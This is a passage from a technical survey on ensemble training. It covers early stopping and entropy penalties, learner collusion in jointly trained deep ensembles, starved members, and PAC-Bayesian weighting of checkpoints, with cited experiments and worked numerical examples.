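Stopping when the validation loss rises can be premature. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that linear classifiers approach the maximum-margin direction only logarithmically in the convergence of the loss. They argue that further training can therefore help even when the training error is zero and the validation loss is rising. The validation loss can rise during such training because the classifier's scale grows. For example, a validation point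 with a margin of −0.1 at a scale of one has a logistic loss of 1.3 at a scale of 10 and 10 at a scale of 100, although the prediction is equally wrong at both. The validation error, meaning the share of wrong predictions, doesn't change with the scale, and the loss of an ensemble whose scale stays at one can't rise for this reason.

### Replacing the stopping time with a penalty

The functional Φ_T suggests that, instead of stopping training at time T, we can add a penalty of strength 1/(2T) and train until the penalised loss stops falling. The minimum then determines the solution, so we don't need to monitor training for the right time to stop.

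In *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) gave an older account of early stopping that uses entropy instead of distance. If a network's starting parameters are random, its parameters after t training steps also follow a distribution. Training improves this distribution's fit to the data but usually reduces its entropy. For a loss with curvature H and a step size s, each step changes the entropy by the average of log|det(I − sH)|. With one parameter, H = 1 and s = 0.1, each step shrinks the spread by 10%, so about a tenth of it remains after 22 steps.

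The goal of Bayesian variational inference is to find a distribution that fits the data well and has high entropy. Maclaurin and colleagues chose the number of training steps using a score that combines the two, which they estimated from the training data alone. On a house-price dataset, the score peaked at about the same iteration as accuracy on held-out data. On handwritten digits, however, the score was highest with 30 hidden neurons, while test results were best with 300. They concluded that the score needed further work before it would be more practical than a validation set.

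Mean-field Langevin dynamics includes the entropy in its objective. With noise level λ and weight decay λ′, its penalty equals λKL(μ ‖ p) plus a constant, where p is the Gaussian density proportional to exp(−λ′‖θ‖²/λ). Any departure of μ from p therefore increases the penalty.

This leads to a guarantee that holds at every stopping time. Suppose that training starts from p, the base models are symmetric enough for the initial ensemble to output zero, and the loss is logistic. The initial objective is then ln 2, or about 0.69. In the limit of small steps and infinitely many particles, the objective never rises, so KL(μₜ ‖ p) is at most 0.69/λ throughout training. A standard entropy inequality shows that the ensembles with KL(μ ‖ p) ≤ K and base models between −1 and +1 have a Rademacher complexity of at most √(2K/N) for N examples. The expected true loss therefore exceeds the expected training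 loss by at most

2√(1.39/(λN)),

however long training lasts and however many parameters each base model has. With 10,000 examples, this is 0.07 for λ = 0.1, 0.24 for λ = 0.01 and 0.74 for λ = 0.001. A strong enough penalty thus does what Nitanda and Suzuki hoped a fixed total mass would do, even for base models that could memorise the labels.

The difficulty is that λ must suit the data. Suppose noise has flipped 20% of the labels and consider three measures. The first is p itself, with a loss of 0.69 and no penalty. The second concentrates on networks that follow the true rule, with a loss of about 0.51. The third concentrates on networks that reproduce the flipped labels as well, with a loss of about 0.31. Assume that the second measure has a KL divergence of 50 from p and the third a divergence of 150. The penalised losses are then:

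- 0.69 for p
- 0.51 + 50λ for the true rule
- 0.31 + 150λ for memorising the labels

The true rule has the lowest total only if λ is between 0.002 and about 0.0036. If λ is smaller, memorising has the lowest total, and if λ is larger, the ensemble learns nothing. The range depends on the amount of noise and on how rare each kind of network is under p, neither of which is known in advance.

Even with a penalty, stopping time also matters in practice. At a noise level as low as λ = 0.002, the known convergence bounds don't guarantee that a run of feasible length will come close to the minimum. The limit on overfitting still applies to an unfinished run, but how much the model has learned depends on when the run ends.

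Several papers prove that the noisy dynamics can also learn efficiently from limited data. Earlier guarantees covered only optimisation, according to *Feature Learning via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Suzuki, Wu and colleagues, 2023). That paper studies sparse parity problems, in which each input is a list of d signs and the label is the product of k of them. It is hard to find which k signs matter because any smaller subset of them is uninformative on its own. For kernel methods, the number of examples needed grows like a power of d that increases with k. The paper proves that for mean-field Langevin dynamics the power doesn't depend on k. With d = 100, a requirement that grew like dᵏ would rise from 10,000 examples for k = 2 to 100 million for k = 4.

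*How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning* (Nitanda and colleagues) considers parity problems in which some inputs vary more than others. If the inputs that vary most also determine the label, the dynamics needs fewer examples and neurons. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) extends the analysis to labels that depend on several unknown directions. The number of examples needed grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of inputs.

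Explicit penalties can have similar benefits without neural networks. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) defines feature learning by how well the learned features align with the target, and links that alignment to faster estimation rates. LASSO (linear regression with an L1 penalty) also meets this definition if it selects the right inputs.

Experiments on sparse parity confirm that the noise level matters. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports the test error of networks trained with noisy gradient descent at many noise levels and training-set sizes. The error generally fell as the noise decreased or the data increased, but moderate noise, around 0.05 in the paper's units, reduced the number of examples needed to learn the parity at all.

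## Compared with finite ensembles: joint or independent training

A common way to build an ensemble of neural networks, called a deep ensemble, is to train the same architecture several times from different random starting points and average the predictions. The networks train independently, so training lowers the average of their individual losses. An infinite ensemble instead trains its networks jointly to minimise the loss of their average prediction. SPGD also does this in practice, because its usable version is ordinary SGD on an ensemble with equal weights. With large networks, joint training usually gives worse ensembles than independent training, even though it directly optimises the average prediction that users rely on.

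### Diversity is the gap between the two losses

For any convex loss l and any example (x, y), Jensen's inequality states that

l(−yE_μ[h_θ(x)]) ≤ E_μ[l(−yh_θ(x))].

The left side is the loss of the models' average output, and the right side is the average of their individual losses. Let A(μ) be this average loss over the whole training set. Then L(μ) ≤ A(μ), and the gap D(μ) = A(μ) − L(μ) depends on how much the models disagree.

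To see how, take one example and let mⱼ be the margin of model j, m̄ the average margin and ℓ(m) = l(−m) the loss at margin m. By Taylor's theorem,

ℓ(mⱼ) = ℓ(m̄) + ℓ′(m̄)(mⱼ − m̄) + ½ℓ″(cⱼ)(mⱼ − m̄)²,

where cⱼ lies between mⱼ and m̄. The middle terms cancel when we average over the models, so the gap is the average of ½ℓ″(cⱼ)(mⱼ − m̄)², a weighted variance. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, prove this for any twice-differentiable loss and take D as their definition of diversity. For squared error, D is exactly the variance of the models' outputs.

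In the earlier example of models A and B, the average exponential loss is 0.756 and the loss of their equal mixture is 0.670, so the diversity is 0.086. The variance of the two margins is 0.25, and half that variance times the curvature of the loss at the average margin is 0.084.

Independent training minimises A and gives no credit for D. As Wenger and colleagues point out, a point mass on the best single model already minimises the average loss. The diversity of a deep ensemble therefore comes from its random starts and the randomness of SGD. Joint training minimises A − D, which gives diversity full credit. We can also give it partial credit:

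A − βD = (1 − β)A + βL.

Training is independent at β = 0 and joint at β = 1.

### Jointly trained deep networks do worse

Jeffares and colleagues compared the two extremes, joint and independent training, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using ensembles of 3 to 10 networks. Independent training was more accurate for all eight network designs, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. Five SqueezeNets reached 56.3% and 42.7%, respectively.

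Jeffares and colleagues used early stopping on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, they also trained for a fixed 100 epochs to see what happens later in training. The gap between test and training loss levelled off for the independent ensembles but grew much larger for the joint ones. They note that validation performance generally peaked well before the end of these runs.

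This is more direct evidence about early stopping than anything in Nitanda and Suzuki's experiments. The jointly trained ensembles still overfitted, even though the members had equal votes that summed to one throughout. However, the loss was cross-entropy (minus the log of the probability given to the right class), which penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than SPGD's losses do.

### Learner collusion

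Jeffares and colleagues blame what they call learner collusion. Suppose the label is 1, the loss is the squared error, and two models output 0.6 and 1.2. Their average is 0.9, with a loss of 0.01. If we add 5 to the first output and subtract 5 from the second, the average loss rises from 0.10 to 22.10 and the diversity from 0.09 to 22.09, but the loss of the average is still 0.01. The models look extremely diverse, although the shifts have added no information.

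If all the models make the same prediction, moving half of the predictions up by c and the other half down by c raises the blended objective by (1 − β)c². For c = 5, the increase is 2.5 at β = 0.9 and zero at β = 1.

They looked for collusion in small networks trained on four regression datasets, and found three signs of it as β approached 1:

- Diversity on test data rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.
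- Removing each model's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's output unchanged, eliminated about half of the diversity at β = 1.
- Dropping 20%, 40% or 60% of the models at random increased the test error much more than at lower values of β.

The last result distinguishes these ensembles from the particle systems of mean-field theory. When particles are nearly independent draws from a measure, removing half of them only doubles the variance of their average. By contrast, the errors of colluding models cancel only when all the models are present.

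Collusion explains why large opposing errors can persist, but it doesn't explain as well how they arise, because at β = 1 the joint loss neither penalises nor rewards opposing shifts. These errors also don't always do harm. On one of the four datasets, which records the performance of Facebook posts, diversity increased enormously while the test error barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by leaving out random members at each training step. This reduced the diversity but also weakened the individual networks, and the ensemble was no better overall.

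Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, argue that their results count against such explanations. They trained a network to recognise speech sounds from recordings of brain activity, averaging its scores over repeated recordings of the same sound before computing the loss. With groups of 100 recordings, balanced accuracy (the mean accuracy over the classes) was 64.1%, against 11.3% when they averaged predictions only after training. On a task with imagined digits, averaging during training did worse (41.8% against 52.6%). One shared network processed every recording, so it could not give one "member" a positive offset and another a negative one. The experiment shows that training on an average can work well, but it is weak evidence about separate networks, which can collude.

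### Members that stop learning

Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, offer a different explanation, in which joint training fails even to minimise the training loss. They study classifiers whose predicted probabilities the ensemble averages. Let pⱼ(yᵢ) be the probability that model j gives to the right label of example i. Under the joint loss, that example's pull on model j is proportional to the model's responsibility,

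rᵢⱼ = pⱼ(yᵢ) / Σₖ pₖ(yᵢ).

If two models assign probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 to the correct label, their responsibilities are also 0.98 and 0.02, so the model that most needs correcting receives almost no correction. Independent training would give each model a weight of 0.5. Giving the average loss a tenth of the total weight raises the worse model's share from 0.02 to 0.068 and keeps every model's share at or above 0.05.

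Lin and colleagues tested this on a problem with two inputs, where the label is certain in two quadrants and a coin flip in the other two. No single logistic regression fits this pattern, but an equal mixture of two kinds does. They used mean-field Langevin dynamics to train 24 voting ensembles of eight logistic regressions each, and 9 were still stuck in a poor arrangement after a long run. With 1% of the weight on the average loss, all 24 found the right arrangement in a hundredth of the time.

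The extra 1% slightly raised the held-out loss, to 0.376 from 0.362 in the few purely joint runs that succeeded. Raising the share to 10% or more gave losses between 0.425 and 0.475, so nearly joint training was the best reliable choice in this problem. The convergence guarantee for the noisy dynamics was little help here, because the purely joint runs did not reach the same solution even with 32 particles and ten million steps.

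Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned ensembles of eight adapters on four language models. Giving the average loss a 10% share lowered the held-out joint loss on all four. They compared six shares on Qwen3-4B, and purely joint training ended with the highest joint loss even on the training data, which collusion alone would not explain. The problem was milder for more capable base models. A model that already gives every right answer a fairly high probability can't have a very small responsibility.

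The two explanations are compatible. Jeffares and colleagues demonstrated collusion in regression, where every model receives the same error signal, so this kind of starvation can't occur. In their classification runs, the jointly trained ensembles also reduced the training loss more slowly, as Lin and colleagues' account predicts.

### Weak members gain from joint training

The size of the members matters as much as the objective. In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2019), Webb, Reynolds and colleagues blended the two objectives in the same way for ensembles that average their networks' scores before converting them into probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, an ensemble of 256 networks with only four hidden neurons each had an error of 16.3% with independent training and 10.3% with β = 0.95.

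On CIFAR-100, using much larger DenseNet networks, they found the opposite. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Ensemble | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 smaller DenseNets | 25.0 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| 8 medium DenseNets | 19.9 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 25.7 |
| 4 larger DenseNets | 17.8 | 18.8 | 20.3 | 22.1 |

A third experiment used ensembles of 16 convolutional networks, with member sizes from 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters. The best β fell steadily as the members grew.

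A tiny network can't fit the data alone. Independent training gives all 256 networks the same task, so they tend to make similar errors, which averaging can't remove. Joint training lets them divide the task. When the networks are large, one can fit the training set by itself, leaving the others little to learn. In Webb and colleagues' jointly trained DenseNet ensembles, one network performed well and all the rest poorly. The network that was ahead after three epochs always ended up dominant.

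Averaging scores makes this possible because a score has no upper limit. Suppose one network in a two-class ensemble of ten scores the right class 50 higher than the wrong one, and the other nine score both classes equally. The right class then leads by 5 on average, which gives it a probability of 0.993, and the error signal that all ten networks share is almost zero.

### Which of these problems SPGD can have

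None of these studies trained SPGD, so the following is inference from the formulas. SPGD's binary models have outputs between −1 and +1, so no single member can dominate. If one of ten models is perfect and the others output zero, the average is 0.1 and the exponential loss is 0.905. The shared error signal is also 0.905, so the other nine continue to learn.

Bounded outputs also limit collusion. If the average output is h̄, the variance of the outputs is at most 1 − h̄², so when the ensemble outputs 0.9, the variance is at most 0.19. As joint training pushes the average towards the label, the networks can disagree less.

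Starvation is still possible. A model that outputs tanh(u) gives the label +1 a probability of (1 + tanh(u))/2, so SPGD's vote amounts to an average of probabilities. Suppose nine models output 0.99 on an example labelled +1 and the tenth outputs −0.99. The slope of tanh for the tenth model is 0.02 and the ensemble's exponential loss is 0.45, so the gradient with respect to the tenth model's u is only 0.009. Training that model alone would raise the gradient to only 0.054 with the same exponential loss, but to 1.99 with the cross-entropy. A confidently wrong SPGD particle therefore learns slowly mainly because its output is bounded, and joint training slows it further.

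If the base networks are flexible enough to reproduce every training label, the best measure puts practically all its mass on networks that do so, and the diversity is then zero. Joint and independent training therefore have the same ideal solution. Under SPGD's objective, training networks to complement each other has a lasting benefit only when no single model can fit the data.

Nitanda and Suzuki's networks are small by current standards and closer to Webb and colleagues' weak members than to their DenseNets. But some of Nitanda and Suzuki's datasets have only a few hundred examples, which even a small network may be able to fit. They compared SPGD only with single models, so we don't know whether the same 10 or 30 networks would have done as well if trained separately.

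The closest test of this kind is in *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, where Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of ten deliberately small networks on a two-dimensional spiral and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On both tasks, the independently trained ensemble had the lowest test accuracy of all the methods, by a substantial margin. On MNIST, joint training by noisy gradient steps reached between 92.6% and 93.2% accuracy over a wide range of noise levels, including zero, so the benefit came from training the networks together, not from the noise.

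### Infinitely many independent members

We can also describe independent training as a flow of a measure. Wild and colleagues start from the average loss A(μ), which is linear in μ. The first variation of A at θ is therefore the loss of the model θ, which doesn't depend on the other models. So the Wasserstein gradient flow of A moves each model by gradient descent on its own loss, which is how people train deep ensembles.

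The particles never interact, so they remain exactly independent for any number of members, and no propagation-of-chaos argument is needed. A vote of M members therefore differs from the infinite ensemble's vote only by Monte Carlo error.

Wild and colleagues prove where the members end up. Suppose the loss has a countable set of local minima m₁, m₂, … and Θᵢ is the set of starting points from which gradient descent leads to mᵢ. Under some technical conditions, the distribution of each member approaches

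μ_∞ = Σᵢ μ₀(Θᵢ) δ_{mᵢ}.

Each minimum gets a weight equal to the share of starting points that lead to it, whatever its loss. For example, if 70% of starting points lead to a minimum with loss 0.3 and 30% to one with loss 0.5, the average loss settles at 0.36. Adding members or training for longer doesn't change this. Real networks usually have connected sets of minima instead of isolated ones, but Wild and colleagues say the result still depends on the starting distribution.

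So even an infinite deep ensemble does not, in general, minimise its own training objective. This matters less than it seems, because a point mass would minimise that objective but would have none of the diversity that makes ensembles useful.

The same framework covers Bayesian methods, whose objective adds a penalty to the average loss. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the particles receive noise but still don't interact. Standard variational methods minimise the same penalised objective over a simple family such as Gaussians, so they can't represent several separate minima. Wild and colleagues also add a penalty that makes particles repel one another, and prove that the particles' distribution then approaches the unique minimiser as their number and the training time go to infinity.

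In experiments on eight regression datasets, however, the plain deep ensemble had the best test score on three, the noisy version on three and the repulsive version on two. Wild and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner to the small number of ensemble members. In an illustration with 2,000 local minima and 20 particles, all three methods left 16 of the particles each alone in a minimum. With so few particles per minimum, noise and repulsion made almost no difference to where the particles ended up.

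### Many small networks or one wide one

If joint training turns several networks into parts of one model, we could instead train one larger model from the start. Jeffares and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal by Taiga Abe and colleagues that deep ensembles are mainly a way to scale small models up to the performance of a single larger one.

Webb and colleagues' tiny networks fit this view. A single network with 1,024 hidden neurons has about as many parameters as the 256 networks with four neurons each, and its error was 10.2%, against 10.3% for the best blend. Averaging the scores of networks with one hidden layer adds up the contributions of all their neurons, so the ensemble and the wide network can compute the same functions. The same is true of Wang and colleagues' spiral experiment, where ten networks of width two, trained jointly, essentially matched one network of width 20. In mean-field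 terms, the ensemble and the wide network both average over neurons, and the grouping into small networks matters only if the groups train separately.

With deeper networks the two are no longer equivalent, and how we divide the budget matters. Webb and colleagues' DenseNet ensembles all used about 12 GB of memory. With independent training, an ensemble of four larger networks had an error of 17.8% and an ensemble of sixteen smaller ones had an error of 25.0%, though the four larger networks also had almost twice as many parameters in total.

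Wang and colleagues found that width alone did not help when fine-tuning a language model. On Llama 3 8B and the eight commonsense datasets used before, a single rank-256 adapter averaged 82.75%, compared with 84.97% for rank-32 adapters. Merging eight separately trained rank-32 adapters into one rank-256 adapter gave 87.00%. The original merging experiments lacked this comparison at equal rank, but the merged adapter still had the benefit of eight training runs.

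Wang and colleagues also trained eight rank-32 adapters jointly by noisy gradient steps and averaged the scores of the eight resulting models. This gave an accuracy of 89.14%, two points above that of the merged adapter from the same method. More than half of the gain came from one dataset of yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 76.25% to 85.48%. They used eight times the training budget, and each prediction takes eight times the computation. They did not average the scores of eight independently trained adapters, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from joint training.

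### Weighting checkpoints instead of choosing one

A finite ensemble can also avoid the choice of a stopping time by including several checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different times) from the same training run. If later checkpoints overfit, we can give them little weight. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, choose the weights by minimising a bound on the ensemble's error rate.

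The bound uses the tandem loss, the share of examples on which two models are both wrong. Its main idea takes three steps:

1. Let W be the total weight of the models that are wrong on an example. If the weighted majority vote is wrong, W is at least ½, so W² is at least ¼.
2. The average of W² over examples equals the weighted average of the tandem loss over all pairs of models, including each model paired with itself.
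3. The error rate of the vote is therefore at most four times the average tandem loss.

For example, if ten models each err on 10% of examples and any two of them err together on 1%, the average tandem loss under equal weights is 1.9% and the bound is 7.6%. If all ten always err together, the bound is 40%.

In practice we can only estimate the tandem loss. PAC-Bayesian theory adds a correction so that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every weighting ρ at once:

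error rate ≤ 4[ T/(1 − a/2) + (2KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (a(1 − a/2)n) ].

Here T is the average tandem loss on n held-out examples, π is a weighting fixed in advance, and a is any number between 0 and 2. With T = 0.019, n = 5,000, δ = 0.05 and ρ = π, the best choice of a gives a bound of about 11%. The bound holds for every weighting simultaneously, so it remains valid when we use the same held-out data to find the best one.

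The bound has to use pairs of models, because a bound based on the average error of individual models is another average loss, and minimising it tends to put all the weight on one model. The tandem loss is lower for pairs whose errors cancel.

Hauptvogel and Igel tested the method on photographs, film reviews and retinal scans. The table gives test accuracy for three of the settings. It covers 24 training runs for each photograph dataset and 8 for the scans, with five or six checkpoints per run.

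| Dataset and network | Single network | Last checkpoints, equal weights | All checkpoints, equal weights | All checkpoints, optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Retinal scans, ResNet50 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 91.3% |

On both photograph datasets, poor checkpoints worsened the ensemble when all checkpoints had equal weight, and optimising the weights fixed this. The optimised weights rarely did much better than keeping only the last checkpoint of each run, but those runs followed training schedules that earlier researchers had tuned.

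On the film reviews, Hauptvogel and Igel used a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles, and saved ten checkpoints in each of eight runs. An equal vote of the final checkpoints was only 72.9% accurate, while a vote of all 80 checkpoints with optimised weights was 87.4% accurate. The stopping time mattered a great deal here, and optimising the weights removed the need to choose it. With an ordinary learning rate, the stopping time hardly mattered on the same data. Forty networks with early stopping scored 87.1%, and forty without it scored 87.2%.

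The guarantees are valid but loose. For a ResNet20 ensemble on CIFAR-10, the bound guaranteed an accuracy of at least 42.5% with equal weights and 74.3% with optimised ones, while the measured accuracy was 93.8%. Hauptvogel and Igel also acknowledge that the comparison with equal weights is uneven, because the optimised ensembles used extra data. They split the held-out examples in half, chose the weights on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves.

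Like the reweighting flow, this method can remove weight from a bad model but can't create a good one, so training still has to run long enough, with checkpoints saved often enough, for the collection to include useful models.

### Costs

The methods also differ in what they require from a user. In the table, each of M members has P parameters, and C is the number of checkpoints per run.

| Method | Parameters in memory during training | Parallel training | Cost of a prediction | Held-out data |
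|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | P, if members train in turn | No communication between members | M members | For the stopping time, unless a fixed schedule sets it |
| SPGD with M particles | MP | Members share their outputs at every step | M members | For the scale and other settings, and possibly the stopping time |
| One wide network of equal size | MP | Only by splitting the network or the data | About M members | For the stopping time and other settings |
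| Weighted checkpoints | P, plus MCP on disk | No communication between runs | Up to MC members | For the weights |
| Merged adapters | Base model plus one adapter, if they train in turn | No communication between adapters | One model | For the stopping time and other settings |

For binary labels, each SPGD particle only has to send its output on the current example and receive one number, the shared factor l′. But at every step they all have to wait for the slowest particle, whereas independent runs can start and finish at any time.

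Joint training can also make it harder to save computation at prediction time. Evaluating only a random subset of an independently trained ensemble reduces accuracy little, but purely joint training makes the members depend on one another, so leaving some out reduces accuracy more. Webb and colleagues found that, for their 256 tiny networks, setting β slightly below 1 restored most of the robustness to leaving members out while keeping the accuracy of joint training.

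Reserving labelled examples to choose the ensemble's weights leaves fewer for training the networks, which matters little when examples are plentiful but more when they are scarce. Hauptvogel and Igel tried to avoid a separate set by training each network on a random sample of the data and using the leftover examples to choose the weights, but the ensembles became less accurate.
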